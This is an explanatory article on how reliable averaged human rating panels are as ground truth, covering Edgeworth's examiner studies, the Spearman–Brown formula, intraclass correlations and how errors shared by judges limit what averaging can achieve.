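# Averaged human panels as a stand-in for ground truth: how many judges are needed and what the average assumes

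## What a panel average is asked to stand for

A panel average is the mean of the ratings that several people separately give to the same thing. Researchers use it where no answer key exists, such as when judging how musical a tune is, how natural a synthetic voice sounds or how well a pupil has written. They treat the mean as the quality of the thing itself. How far the mean can be trusted depends on how many people contribute to it and on what their mistakes have in common.

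*MusicEval* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) is a typical example of the procedure. Liu and colleagues collected 2,748 music clips that 31 AI models had generated from written descriptions, and recruited two teachers and twelve experienced students from music conservatories to judge them. Five of the fourteen judges independently rated each clip from 1 to 5 for overall musical impression and again for how well it fitted the description, and Liu and colleagues averaged the five scores on each measure. They then trained a program to predict these averages, which they call "ground-truths" when describing how they tested it on clips not used in training. In that test, its predictions correlated with the human averages at 0.61 for musical impression and 0.44 for fit to the description, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship.

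Essay marking works the same way. In 1966 an early computer system, Project Essay Grade, used word counts, sentence length and punctuation to predict human raters' marks. *Agreement Between Large Language Models and Human Raters in Essay Scoring* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reviews 65 recent studies of language models as markers. It notes that most research in the field still uses human marks as the benchmark, although human markers disagree among themselves.

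Engineers who test speech and video call the panel average the mean opinion score. *The VoiceMOS Challenge 2026* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the latest round of a yearly contest to predict this score, in which the best entry for the quality of cleaned-up speech reached a rank correlation of 0.779 with listeners' averages. Linguists ask people how similar two words are in meaning and check computer models against the mean reply. *SHOE* (2026) applies the idea to 500 pairs of human–object interactions (a person doing something with an object). In DICES, a dataset on chatbot safety, 123 people judged each of 350 conversations.

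Not every question needs a panel. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026), a guide to checking records of what AI systems have done, recommends one careful person for questions with a measurable answer, such as whether a call to a software tool succeeded. It recommends several people for questions such as whether a reply was harmful, "as they will often disagree and have biases". Averaging their judgments reduces the effect of disagreement but does not remove a bias they share.

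### Items, judges and errors

An *item* is one thing that people judge, such as an essay, a scan, a pair of words or a chatbot's answer. A *judge* is one person who rates items, also called a rater, annotator, examiner or expert, depending on the field. The *panel average* is the mean of several judges' separate ratings of one item. When judges choose a category instead of a number, researchers often use the *majority label*, the category that most of the panel chose.

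Either summary loses information. If five judges split three to two on whether a comment is toxic, the majority label is the same as if all five had agreed. Scores of 3, 3, 3, 3 and 3 have the same mean as scores of 1, 1, 3, 5 and 5. *RAVEL* (2026), a study of AI-written texts, averages two judges' scores for each text and describes this as "preserving the diversity of human judgments", but a mean does not show how much the two judges disagreed.

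Now suppose that each item does have a true quality. Any one rating then breaks down into parts:

rating = true quality + shared error + individual error

*Individual error* is peculiar to one judge, such as a lapse of attention or a dislike of the saxophone. *Shared error* is common to all the judges of an item. Averaging k ratings leaves the true quality and the shared error unchanged, but it shrinks the individual errors because some are too high and others too low. If those errors are unrelated, their typical size in the average is divided by the square root of k. In *SHOE*, judges' ratings of the same pair spread around their mean by about 0.76 of a point on a scale from 0 to 4. Dividing by the square root of five gives 0.34, the typical individual error left in a five-judge average. With twenty judges, it would fall to 0.17. Neither figure includes the effect of a misconception that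 all the judges hold, because it does not make their ratings differ.

With an unlimited number of judges from the same population, individual errors would cancel out and the average would settle on a fixed number, the *consensus value*, which equals the true quality plus the judges' shared error. The MusicEval averages show how quickly pooling ratings can bring the average close to this value. *The AudioMOS Challenge 2025* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used those averages to rank competing prediction programs, mainly by whether each program put the music generators in the right order. The test set held 413 clips from 30 generators, so each generator's score pooled nearly 70 ratings. With that many ratings, one judge's error hardly changes a generator's score, but a taste common to conservatory musicians affects it as much as it affects the score of a single clip.

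### How many judges studies use

*Building better AI benchmarks* (Korn and Welty, 2026) reports that most researchers who build AI evaluations use one to five judges per item. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Welty and colleagues, 2026) puts the usual range at three to five. Panels in speech research are a little larger, and those in the 2026 VoiceMOS contest had about four to nine listeners per sample.

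Papers often give weak reasons for the number of judges they use. *Beyond Naturalness* (2026), which had three professional linguists rate each sample of synthetic speech, calls three "the practical minimum" for a stable estimate of a common agreement statistic. That reason concerns measuring agreement and doesn't establish how good the resulting average is. Many papers don't give the number. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to extract the details of 2,667 rating and labelling tasks from 1,603 papers in language research. For 36.8% of tasks from 2022 to 2025, the papers didn't state how many people had judged each item, compared with 31.1% in the previous four years. Majority voting settled disagreements in 12% of the recent tasks. For about three-quarters, the papers described no way of resolving disagreements, a category that includes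 plain averaging.

In *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024) see an "often hidden" assumption behind these habits that human responses are reliable enough to serve as a single authoritative standard. They, along with Korn and Welty, argue that the usual panels are often too small even to provide such a standard.

### Reliability and validity

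A measurement is *reliable* if repeating it under similar conditions gives similar results. It is *valid* if it follows the quality it is meant to measure. Unofficial Google Data Science's *Measuring Validity and Reliability of Human Ratings* explains the difference with a bathroom scale. If the readings vary, the owner can step on several times and take the mean, which improves reliability. If the scale always reads five pounds too heavy, the mean will be five pounds too heavy as well.

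Panels can go wrong in the same way, and the error is harder to see. Suppose three teachers mark three essays out of 20, we know the true marks, and all three teachers unknowingly reward length.

| Essay | True mark | Teacher A | Teacher B | Teacher C | Panel average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short and well argued | 15 | 10 | 11 | 9 | 10 |
| Middling in both respects | 12 | 12 | 13 | 11 | 12 |
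| Long and padded | 9 | 15 | 14 | 16 | 15 |

Each teacher's marks stay within one mark of the panel average, and the marks of every pair of teachers correlate above 0.9. The panel is reliable by any ordinary check, yet it ranks the essays in the reverse of their true order. Adding a fourth teacher with the same habit, or even a fortieth, would barely change the averages. Using the panel to test a machine would be worse, because a program that only counted words would match it almost perfectly, while one that gave every essay its true mark would correlate with it at −0.99.

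Shared error does not always do this much damage. If the teachers had been two marks too strict with every essay, the order of the essays and all the correlations would have stayed the same. The error would have mattered only to someone who needed the absolute marks, for instance to set a pass line. The harmful kind of shared error varies from item to item, like the error caused by a preference for longer essays.

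High reliability does not prove validity, but low reliability counts against it, because ratings that change at random from one panel to the next cannot be following anything closely. Agreement statistics are attractive partly because researchers can use them to check for this problem from the ratings alone, though a good result does not rule out other problems.

### Two meanings of independence

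Papers often state that judges worked "independently", a word with two meanings that are easy to confuse. In the everyday sense, judges are independent if they do not consult one another or see one another's scores. Researchers can arrange this, as they did for the five musicians who heard each MusicEval clip.

Judges are independent in the statistical sense if their errors are unrelated once the item is fixed. Their ratings should still rise and fall together across items, since they are looking at the same essays and some essays are better than others. But the errors left after subtracting each item's true quality should show no pattern. In the table, these errors are −5, −4 and −6 for the short essay and +6, +5 and +7 for the long one, so they move together even though the teachers may never have met. The square-root rule for shrinking error requires independence in this statistical sense.

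Keeping judges apart prevents copying, which is one source of shared error. Other sources remain, and even careful studies introduce several of them through their procedures.

Judges who don't confer may still work from the same checklist. For a test of whether AI-generated images get their facts right, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *KnowVis*, had five annotators independently answer 288 pass-or-fail questions about 50 cases. Each question was about one visible sign that an image was correct. All five gave the same answer to about 83% of the questions. But if a question on a shared list is about the wrong sign, all the annotators can pass the same faulty image.

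Judges may also have passed the same screening test. For one set of audio ratings in the 2025 AudioMOS contest, Meta trained a pool of 158 annotators and admitted only those whose scores on two of the four scales correlated above 0.7 with experts' scores on a reference set. Ten of them then rated each sample. Such a screen removes careless annotators, but it also favours those who share any systematic blind spot the experts have. For MusicEval, Liu and colleagues used a milder screen, discarding the scores of any judge who gave a human-made recording less than 3 out of 5.

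Shared training has a similar effect. The three linguists in *Beyond Naturalness* began with a pilot round of 50 samples and reviewed their disagreements together, after which the researchers revised the guidelines. This is a good way to get judges to apply a rule consistently, but it spreads a mistaken rule just as well as a sound one. Finally, the item itself may mislead anyone who looks at it, as a padded essay or a confident wrong answer can, and changing the judges' working conditions won't prevent that.

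Most people on a panel rate many items, and a severe judge is severe on all of them, so a thousand ratings from a panel hold less information than one rating from each of a thousand people. Pandita and colleagues used simulation to measure how this affects the number of ratings needed to tell a sound model from a deliberately degraded copy. Their data were social media comments that raters had scored for toxicity in batches of 20. Comparing the models by accuracy took 500 ratings when the simulation ignored the batches, and 2,500 when it kept each batch with its own raters.

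### Three views of the average

A panel average can be wrong only if there is a correct answer apart from the panel's own judgments. *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels* (2021) separates cases in which each item has a correct label, and the panel is the best available proxy for it, from cases in which the panel expresses human preferences and those preferences are the standard. People who use panel averages disagree about which case they are in and how much error judges share. They hold three main positions, and each leads to a different answer about how many judges a study needs.

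One view is that a panel's average differs from the true score only because of individual judges' errors. The economist Francis Edgeworth took this position in 1888, when he defined the true mark of an examination script as the mean of the marks that many competent examiners would give it. On this view, the number of judges needed can be calculated from how much error is tolerable and how closely individual judges agree. For example, *PainterBench* (2026), a test of drawings by AI models, sets a target of 0.75 for the reliability of the panel's scores, estimates agreement from a pilot with 30 drawings, and settles on twelve ratings per question after allowing for the uncertainty of so small a pilot.

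Another view is that the average is an estimate that keeps the errors the judges share. On this view, adding judges helps at first but later adds very little, because another judge of the same sort would repeat the error that remains. It then makes more sense to look for judges of a different sort or an outside check on the truth. *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels* shows that, where a correct label exists, a larger panel can be a less reliable stand-in for it than a smaller one.

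The remaining view is that the average is a summary that discards real disagreement. If differences between people lead them to disagree about whether a joke is offensive, that disagreement is part of the finding, and a more precise mean still leaves it out. A study then needs enough judges from each group whose opinion matters to show how opinion divides. The D3code dataset takes this approach, with judgments of offensiveness from 4,309 people in 21 countries, balanced by gender and age.

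## The view that the average is the true score

In *Problems in Probabilities* (1890), Edgeworth set out to calculate how far success in a competitive examination depends on which examiner marks the papers. He needed a correct mark to compare the actual one with, but a piece of Latin prose has no answer key, so he used the "true mark", the mean of the marks that an indefinite number of equally competent examiners would give. An examiner's error is the difference between their mark and this mean.

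The method came from the physical sciences. Traub recounts in *Classical Test Theory in Historical Perspective* that by the eighteenth century people commonly took the mean of repeated measurements "for truth". In 1755, however, the mathematician Thomas Simpson reported that some prominent people still thought one careful observation was as good as the mean of many. Simpson defended the mean by treating each observation as one of many that the same procedure might have produced, with a definite chance of each size of error. Edgeworth similarly assumed that the marks examiners give to one piece of work scatter in a stable pattern. He admitted that the step from physical quantities to "degrees of intellectual quality" was rather abrupt, and tried to make it less so by asking people to guess measurable things such as his weight.

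### How far examiners differ

Edgeworth had marks from 28 "highly competent" examiners for a single piece of Latin prose, and marks from two examiners who had each graded the same 400 English compositions. In both cases he worked out the typical difference between two examiners' marks for the same work, as a percentage of the average mark. It was 20% for the Latin prose and 30% for the English compositions (67 marks on an average of 227).

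Part of that 30% arose because one examiner gave about 20 marks more than the other throughout. Edgeworth thought this difference perhaps ought not to count, because it left the candidates' order unchanged. He removed it by subtracting the square of 20 from the square of 67 and taking the square root, which left a typical difference of 64 marks, or 28%. Since both examiners err, one examiner's typical distance from the true mark is the typical distance between two examiners divided by the square root of two. This is about 14% of the average mark for the Latin prose and 20% for the English compositions.

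These errors affected which candidates succeeded. In one examination, 171 people competed for 50 government clerkships. Edgeworth estimated that a different set of equally competent examiners would most probably have replaced seven of the 50 winners, and that only 17 of the winners had scored high enough to be practically safe. For the India Civil Service, he put the "failure of justice" at 8% of the successful candidates when he compared one set of examiners with another, and at about 6% when he took the average of many examiners as the just verdict.

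Defining the true mark as the mean of all competent examiners' marks made these calculations possible, and the definition is hard to replace. Someone who thinks this mean is too low for a certain essay has to give reasons. If those reasons come from reading the essay, that person has become another examiner, and their mark should be included in the mean.

In 1907 Wells, in *A Statistical Study of Literary Merit*, went further and argued that literary merit is only the impression a writer makes on a group of people. He wrote that merit nobody recognises is "not merit at all in any legitimate sense of the term". He had 20 people, mostly graduate students of English at Columbia University, rank ten American authors by general merit and by ten separate qualities, such as charm and clearness. Hawthorne and Poe nearly tied for first. If merit is the group's impression, the group as a whole cannot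 be mistaken about it, and the only possible error is that these 20 people were unusual.

Wells did not hold this view consistently. He thought it very possible that Poe's "true position" was higher than Hawthorne's, and remarked that any prejudice among the judges would probably count more against Poe. But a prejudice shared by the whole group is part of the impression Poe makes on it. By Wells's own definition, such a prejudice lowers Poe's merit, and Poe has no true position apart from the one the group gives him.

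### A true score by definition

Psychologists built a general theory of measurement, now called classical test theory, on the same idea. Brennan (2021) gives its basic equation as X = T + E, where X is the observed score, T the true score and E the error. Nobody can observe T or E, so the equation has no definite meaning until someone defines them. T is usually defined as the expected value of X over replications, meaning the value the mean would approach if the measurement were repeated forever. For a panel, a replication is another judge from the same population rating the same item, so T is the item's consensus value.

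By this definition, the errors on an item average zero, because deviations from a mean always do. No evidence about judges could overturn this. T also doesn't depend on any outside fact for its meaning, so any item that judges can rate has a true score, whether it is an essay, a joke or a synthetic voice.

The definition suits panels better than it suits the tests for which psychologists developed it. A person who takes the same test a thousand times learns, remembers and gets tired, so independent replications can only be imagined. Lord and Novick, whose 1968 book became the standard statement of the theory, had to borrow a thought experiment in which someone washes the subject's brain between answers. On a panel, a second judge who has not seen the first judge's score provides a real replication, and a researcher can add more judges.

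One part of the theory is not true by definition. It assumes that the error in one measurement is independent of the error in another, which Traub calls a crucial assumption. The psychologist William Brown disputed this in 1910, and in 1913 he published results that he said showed errors of measurement were not accidental. Charles Spearman, who had founded the theory in 1904, replied that his formulas applied only to "accidental" errors, not "regular" ones, and that an investigator who found linked errors should design a better experiment. For a panel, that means drawing the judges at random from the population and keeping them apart, so that their deviations from the population's consensus value are unrelated. The assumption fails if the judges confer or all come from one subgroup of the population.

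### From one judge to a panel

From this assumption it is possible to work out how reliable an average is from the reliability of one judge. Write V(T) for the variance of the true scores across items, which measures how much the items really differ on this view, and V(E) for the variance of the errors in single ratings. True scores and errors are uncorrelated, so single ratings have a variance of V(T) + V(E). Two judges who rate the same items have only the true scores in common. The covariance of their ratings is therefore V(T), and their correlation is the single-judge reliability:

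ICC(1) = V(T) / (V(T) + V(E))

Now take the average of k judges. It equals the true score plus the mean of k errors. The variance of a sum of k unrelated errors is k times V(E), and dividing the sum by k divides its variance by k squared, which leaves V(E)/k. The true score is the same in every rating, so averaging does not change V(T). The correlation between the averages of two separate panels of k judges is therefore

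ICC(k) = V(T) / (V(T) + V(E)/k)

To express this through ICC(1), choose units in which single ratings have a variance of 1. Then V(T) equals ICC(1) and V(E) equals 1 − ICC(1). Putting these in and multiplying the top and bottom by k gives

ICC(k) = k·ICC(1) / (1 + (k−1)·ICC(1))

This is the Spearman–Brown formula, which Spearman and Brown published in adjacent journal articles in 1910. If a single judge has a reliability of 0.2, the average of five judges has a reliability of 0.56 and the average of thirteen has a reliability of 0.76. Solving the formula for k gives the panel size needed to reach a chosen reliability.

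By the same algebra, the correlation between a panel's averages and the true scores is the square root of ICC(k). Psychologists call this correlation the index of reliability. For a panel with a reliability of 0.95, it is 0.97. Perhaps the greatest attraction of this approach is that a researcher with only the ratings can say how closely the averages follow the truth, as long as the truth is what the theory defines it to be.

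Reliability also depends on the items, because V(T) appears in the formula. Suppose a set of items has a single-judge reliability of 0.59, and a researcher keeps only those of middling quality, which halves the variance of the true scores. The same judges, with errors of the same size, now have a reliability of 0.42. High reliability may therefore mean that the judges are precise, or only that the items were easy to tell apart.

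### Severe and lenient judges

The derivation put every difference between judges into a single error term. But one judge may simply mark lower than another on everything, like the stricter of Edgeworth's two examiners, and whether that counts as error depends on what the ratings are for. Shrout and Fleiss (1979), in *Intraclass Correlations*, showed how much this choice matters. "Intraclass correlation" is the general name for coefficients of the ICC type, and they described six forms of it. Their example has four judges rating six items. *Intraclass Correlation*, a textbook chapter, reprints the ratings along with the averages:

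| Judge | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 | Item 5 | Item 6 | Judge's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | 9 | 6 | 8 | 7 | 10 | 6 | 7.67 |
| Judge 2 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 5 | 2 | 2.5 |
| Judge 3 | 5 | 3 | 6 | 2 | 6 | 4 | 4.33 |
| Judge 4 | 8 | 2 | 8 | 6 | 9 | 7 | 6.67 |
| Panel average | 6 | 3 | 6.5 | 4 | 7.5 | 4.75 | 5.29 |

Judge 1 gives marks three times as high as Judge 2, yet all four judges give item 5 their highest mark. The figures that Shrout and Fleiss report make it possible to split the variance into three parts: about 2.6 for differences between items, 5.2 for differences in severity between judges, and 1.0 for everything else. Severity varies twice as much as the items do. The six coefficients for these 24 ratings run from 0.17 to 0.91:

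| How the coefficient treats the judges | One judge | Average of four |
|---|---|---|
| As if each item had its own set of judges | 0.17 | 0.44 |
| Same judges for every item, severity counted as error | 0.29 | 0.62 |
| Same judges for every item, severity ignored | 0.71 | 0.91 |

Coefficients that count severity as error measure *agreement*, and those that ignore it measure *consistency*. Ten Hove, Jorgensen and van der Ark, in *Updated Guidelines on Selecting an Intraclass Correlation Coefficient for Interrater Reliability*, advise choosing by the kind of conclusion a study is meant to support. An examination board with a fixed pass mark needs agreement, while a study that only ranks items, or correlates their scores with something else, needs consistency, provided that the same judges rated all the items. Edgeworth chose consistency when he removed the 20-mark difference between his examiners.

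This condition often fails. In MusicEval, five of the fourteen judges rated each clip, so a clip that happened to get severe judges would look worse than it was. For such designs, Ten Hove and colleagues add part of the variance in judges' severity back into the error, and they add more when the sets of judges overlap less from item to item. When no two items share a judge, they add all of it, and agreement and consistency become the same.

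Researchers have also disagreed about whether the judges in a study stand for a larger population. Shrout and Fleiss treated the consistency coefficients as the right ones when the judges are "the only judges of interest". Ten Hove and colleagues reply that this is seldom if ever the case. They point out that even the justices of the United States Supreme Court retire, and that other candidates could have sat in their place. If the judges in a study were the entire population, there would be no wider group to generalise to, and it would be unclear what a reliability coefficient meant. Edgeworth's definition also requires a larger population, since his true mark is defined by an indefinite number of examiners, not just the two who marked the scripts.

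### More than one source of error

A pupil's score can depend on the writing topic and the day of marking as well as on the judges. Lee Cronbach and colleagues developed *generalizability theory* in the 1960s and 1970s to handle several such sources of error at once. They replaced the true score with the *universe score*, the average over every combination of judges, tasks and occasions that the investigator would accept as a fair measurement. Investigators first estimate how much variance each source contributes. They then calculate, in a *decision study*, how reliable the scores would be with other numbers of judges or tasks.

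*Introduction to Generalizability Theory* (2025), a set of slides from the National Council on Measurement in Education, gives an example in which each person does three tasks and two raters score them. The variance between people's universe scores is 0.25. When scores are averaged over tasks and raters, the error variance for comparing people with one another is 0.09. Of this, 0.05 arises because different people do better on different tasks, 0.02 because raters favour different people, and 0.02 is a remainder. The coefficient for comparing people is therefore 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.09), or 0.74. For judging people against a fixed standard, the difficulty of the tasks and the severity of the raters also count, which raises the error variance to 0.12 and lowers the coefficient to 0.68.

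Even an unlimited number of raters would remove both contributions of 0.02 but not the 0.05 that comes from the choice of tasks, so the coefficient for comparing people could not rise above 0.83. The average mark from a large panel comes close to an essay's true mark, but if the panel marks only one essay by each pupil, that average may still be a poor measure of how well the pupil writes.

*Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025) found the same pattern in real essay marking. With only one human rater, a writing test needed at least four prompts of each type to reach its target reliability. With two tasks and two raters, the coefficient was 0.81 for human raters and 0.71 for language models. Using language models as raters also adds sources of error that human panels lack. In *Language-model ratings of depression reflect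 the rater more than the patient* (2026), these include the choice of model and the template.

### The WordSim-353 replications

The theory predicts that two separate panels will produce nearly the same averages even if single judges agree only moderately. Wong and Paritosh (2022), in *k-Rater Reliability*, tested this on WordSim-353, a set of 353 word pairs that researchers have used for two decades to test how well computer models measure word similarity. Thirteen people rated the similarity of each pair, and almost everyone who uses the dataset uses only the average of their ratings. From the original ratings, Wong and Paritosh calculated a reliability of 0.59 for one judge and 0.95 for the average of thirteen, the value the Spearman–Brown formula gives for thirteen judges.

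Wong and Paritosh then checked the calculation by repeating the rating work twice. In each replication, workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk followed the original instructions and supplied thirteen new ratings for every pair. Agreement between the two replications was 0.574 for single ratings and 0.940 for averages of thirteen. They also applied the Spearman–Brown formula to just two ratings per pair from one replication to predict the agreement for larger panels. The predictions closely matched the observed figures for panels of up to thirteen judges.

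This is good evidence for the arithmetic. If the workers' errors had been linked within each panel, through copying or in some other way, the formula would have predicted a larger gain than the second panel confirmed. But both new panels came from the same platform and worked from the same instructions, so 0.940 measures how closely each came to the consensus of people like themselves, not how closely either matched the thirteen people who made the original dataset.

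Wong and Paritosh recommend reporting two reliability figures, that of a single rating to describe the rating process and that of the average to describe the resulting data. Researchers in language technology usually report only the first, even though they average their ratings and nobody uses the single ones. A reader who sees 0.59 may then dismiss a dataset whose averages have a reliability of 0.95. The mistake matters most for subjects such as emotion and toxicity, where single judges rarely agree well. Wong and Paritosh also note that no known formula derives the reliability of a panel's majority label from that of a single judge, as can be done for means.

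Researchers can also make the opposite mistake. Shrout and Fleiss describe a 1972 study in which 30 observers rated the interpersonal warmth of 15 people. The investigator correctly reported a reliability of 0.90 for the average of the 30, but then drew conclusions about how a single observer perceives warmth. The reliability of a single observer, which she did not report, was below 0.30. The right figure to use depends on whether the claim is about a panel's average or an individual observer.

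### Whose consensus, and of what

Edgeworth's definition requires the examiners to be equally competent, but the mathematics provides no way to identify such examiners. Wells proposed choosing the judges who vary least. He reasoned that people who had never heard of his ten authors would rank them almost at random, while those who had made a special study of them would differ very little. He added the condition "in the absence of constant error" but doubted that it held, because he expected well-informed judges to show constant deviations that depended on when and where they lived. Choosing judges because they agree may therefore select people with the same education rather than people with the best judgment.

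In *Generalizability Theory*, Brennan (2025) states that the individual investigator decides which raters make up the universe, and that the theory does not presume any particular definition of it. Two investigators can therefore accept different kinds of judge, obtain different true scores for the same essay, and both be right by the definition. The population can also change over time. Wong and Paritosh considered it impossible to recreate the conditions of the original WordSim study because the people available as raters had changed. Nobody can now draw a fresh panel from the population whose true scores the 2001 averages estimated.

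Even once the judges are settled, researchers have to show that the judges' consensus is the quality being studied. The case is strong for the similarity of two words, because it is hard to see what similarity of meaning could be apart from how speakers understand the words. It is weak for a tumour on a scan, because the patient either has the disease or does not, whatever a thousand radiologists would say on average. The reliability coefficients are calculated the same way in both cases. Traub quotes an early example of how easily consensus or an average can be confused with the quality itself. In 1916 the psychologist Truman Kelley calculated the index of reliability for a forty-word spelling test and described it as the correlation between the test and a person's "true spelling ability". The theory had given him only the correlation with the average score on an endless series of similar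 tests.

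## The view that judges share errors that averaging keeps

A biopsy can show that a whole panel of radiologists was wrong about a scan. Anyone who accepts such a result treats the correct answer as independent of the panel's judgments, and the panel average as an estimate that still contains any error the radiologists share.

### Splitting the true score in two

If quality exists independently of the panel's judgements, the true score of classical test theory is the sum of quality and shared error. For example, radiologists might read mammograms from many patients and rate how far a tumour has advanced. Quality is the actual extent of the disease. Shared error comes from features that mislead every radiologist, such as dense tissue that looks like a growth, and it varies from patient to patient. Individual error is specific to one radiologist. If the three parts are uncorrelated, their variances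 add up to the variance of a single rating. In units where that variance is 1, quality might contribute 0.3, shared error 0.1 and individual error 0.6.

Quality and shared error both contribute to the covariance between two radiologists' ratings of the same scans. That covariance is 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.40, and because each radiologist's ratings have a total variance of 1, the single-judge reliability is also 0.40. Averaging ten ratings cuts the variance of the individual errors from 0.6 to 0.06 and leaves the other two parts unchanged. The averages then have a variance of 0.46, of which 0.40 would be shared with a second panel of ten. The panel reliability is therefore 0.40/0.46, or 0.87, as the Spearman–Brown formula predicts.

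But only 0.3 of the 0.46 comes from the disease. The correlation between the averages and the real extent of the disease is the square root of 0.3/0.46, which is 0.81. A researcher who took the consensus value for the truth would have reported the square root of the panel reliability, 0.93. More radiologists can remove only the last 0.06, so the correlation with the disease can never pass the square root of 0.3/0.4, or 0.87. (The match with the reliability of ten radiologists is a coincidence.)

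| Radiologists | Panel reliability | Correlation with the consensus value | Correlation with the disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.63 | 0.55 |
| 5 | 0.77 | 0.88 | 0.76 |
| 10 | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.81 |
| 20 | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.84 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.86 |
| Unlimited | 1 | 1 | 0.87 |

These figures hold only if the shared error is unrelated to quality. If the error favors lower-quality work, as it did with the three teachers who rewarded length, the result can be far worse.

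### Hogarth's formula

In 1978 the psychologist Robin Hogarth published a formula for the validity of an average that does not require anyone to split the variance into parts. Broomell and Budescu (2009), in *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, give it in a form equivalent to this:

validity of the average = √k · v / √(1 + (k−1)·r)

Here v is the average correlation between one judge's ratings and the truth, and r is the average correlation between two judges' ratings. If each judge's ratings have a variance of 1, averaging k judges' ratings keeps the covariance with the truth at the average for a single judge but lowers the variance to (1 + (k−1)·r)/k. Dividing the covariance by the square root of that variance gives the formula.

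For the radiologists, v is the square root of 0.3, or 0.55, and r is 0.40. With ten radiologists, the numerator is 1.73 and the denominator is 2.14, which gives 0.81 again. As k grows, the result approaches v/√r, the same ceiling of 0.87.

To use the formula, a researcher needs the true answers for at least a sample of items, because there is no other way to find v. Predictions for other panel sizes can then be very accurate. *Averaging Multiple Judges to Improve Validity* (1990), written to help plan clinical research, found that a simple equation predicts the validity of an average extremely accurately for any number of judges.

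### How many independent judges a panel is worth

Another way to express the loss is to ask how many judges with unrelated errors would do as well as the panel. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a set of dependent sources is equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones. In the simplest case, every judge's errors have the same variance and every pair of judges has the same correlation, ρ, between their errors. The equivalent number of independent judges is then

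k / (1 + (k−1)·ρ)

The variance of a radiologist's total error is 0.7, the sum of 0.1 from the shared error and 0.6 from the individual error. The correlation between two radiologists' errors, ρ, is therefore 0.1/0.7, or 0.14, and ten radiologists count as 4.4 with independent errors. The error in the average of ten has a variance of 0.1 + 0.6/10, or 0.16, which matches 0.7/4.4. A hundred radiologists count as 6.6, and an unlimited number count as 7, which is 1/ρ.

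Even a correlation of 0.14 between judges' errors more than halves the worth of a ten-person panel. Clemen and Winkler described the upper bounds as "remarkably low". Morrison and Schmittlein (1991) also found the result surprising, and looked for a geometrical explanation in *How Many Forecasters Do You Really Have*. They wrote that one more correlated expert usually adds "very little".

Economic forecasts can test the formula because the true figures eventually come out. Clemen and Winkler (1986), in *Combining Economic Forecasts*, compared four major econometric models' predictions of growth in US gross national product. For nominal growth one quarter ahead, the errors of any two models correlated at 0.86 on average, which by the formula makes the four models equivalent to 1.12 independent ones. Averaging n independent forecasts of equal accuracy would divide the mean squared error by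 n, so averaging these four should divide it by about 1.12. It fell from a typical 20.1 for one model to 18.2, a factor of 1.11.

The formula needs the correlation between judges' *errors*. The correlation between their *ratings* is usually larger, because good judges' ratings rise and fall together with the truth. Using the radiologists' 0.40 in the formula instead of 0.14 would make ten of them count as 2.2 and an unlimited number as 2.5. If the 0.40 came entirely from quality and none of it from shared error, the formula would still give 2.2, although ten radiologists with unrelated errors would count as ten.

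The 2.2 is the factor by which averaging raises the *square* of the validity, from 0.30 for one radiologist to 0.65 for ten, not the number of independent judges. It is easy to confuse the two because the denominators of their formulas look the same. Broomell and Budescu use one symbol for both correlations and call the formulas "essentially, equivalent".

### Agreement as reliability or as redundancy

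Researchers who equate the truth with the consensus value read a correlation between judges as reliability, and the higher it is, the more they trust the data. Those who place the truth outside the panel have a reason to worry about the same figure, since judges who agree may be repeating one another's mistakes. The ratings cannot settle the matter. Quality and shared error both appear in every judge's rating of an item, so the ratings reveal only the sum of their variances. The sum of 0.4 in the example could have come about in very different ways:

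| Variance from quality | Variance from shared error | Reliability of ten judges | Correlation of their average with quality | Equivalent number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0 | 0.87 | 0.93 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.87 | 0.81 | 4.4 |
| 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.87 | 0.47 | 2.5 |

A researcher with only the ratings would see the same thing in all three cases, however many judges and items the study had.

Psychologists have argued over the same ambiguity in defining expertise. In 1974, Hillel Einhorn proposed that agreement about which evidence matters and how to weigh it is a condition of expertise. But the pathologists he studied weighed the evidence in biopsy slides very differently. David Weiss and James Shanteau replied in 2003 that agreement with other experts is neither necessary nor sufficient. They proposed scoring each expert alone, by how sharply they distinguish different cases and how consistently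 they judge the same case twice. A radiologist who reliably mistakes dense tissue for disease would score well. Broomell and Budescu object that this score, like agreement, ignores whether the expert is right.

Low agreement between judges limits how valid their ratings can be. If two judges' ratings each correlate at v with the truth (their validity), they must correlate with each other at 2v² − 1 or more. Two judges with validities of 0.9 must therefore correlate at 0.62 or more, and two who correlate at only 0.2 cannot both have validities above 0.77. But Cooke (2025), in *Wisdom or Madness*, found that agreement among experts did not predict how well a panel performed, using data from panels whose forecasts could later be compared with the outcomes.

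### Why experts correlate

Broomell and Budescu modeled why judges' opinions correlate. In their model, each judge sees the same cues, or pieces of evidence, such as test results or past sales. The judge's opinion is a weighted average of the cues plus random noise. Two judges agree more if the cues are correlated, if the judges weigh them similarly and if the noise is small.

Suppose two radiologists use two cues, the size of a patch and the irregularity of its outline. One gives size twice the weight of outline, and the other does the opposite. If the cues are unrelated, the radiologists' noise-free opinions correlate at 0.80, because both use both cues. If large patches also tend to have irregular outlines, with a correlation of 0.5 between the cues, the opinions correlate at 0.93. Adding noise to each radiologist's opinions, with one-ninth of the variance of the noise-free opinions, lowers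 this to 0.84.

In most realistic settings of the model, agreement between experts depends more on how correlated the cues are than on how similarly the experts weigh them. Broomell and Budescu also simulated groups of 1,000 experts who used eight cues and weighed them in different patterns, and the differences in weights changed agreement only slightly. People who look at the same evidence can therefore disagree about what matters and still reach much the same conclusions, including the same wrong ones.

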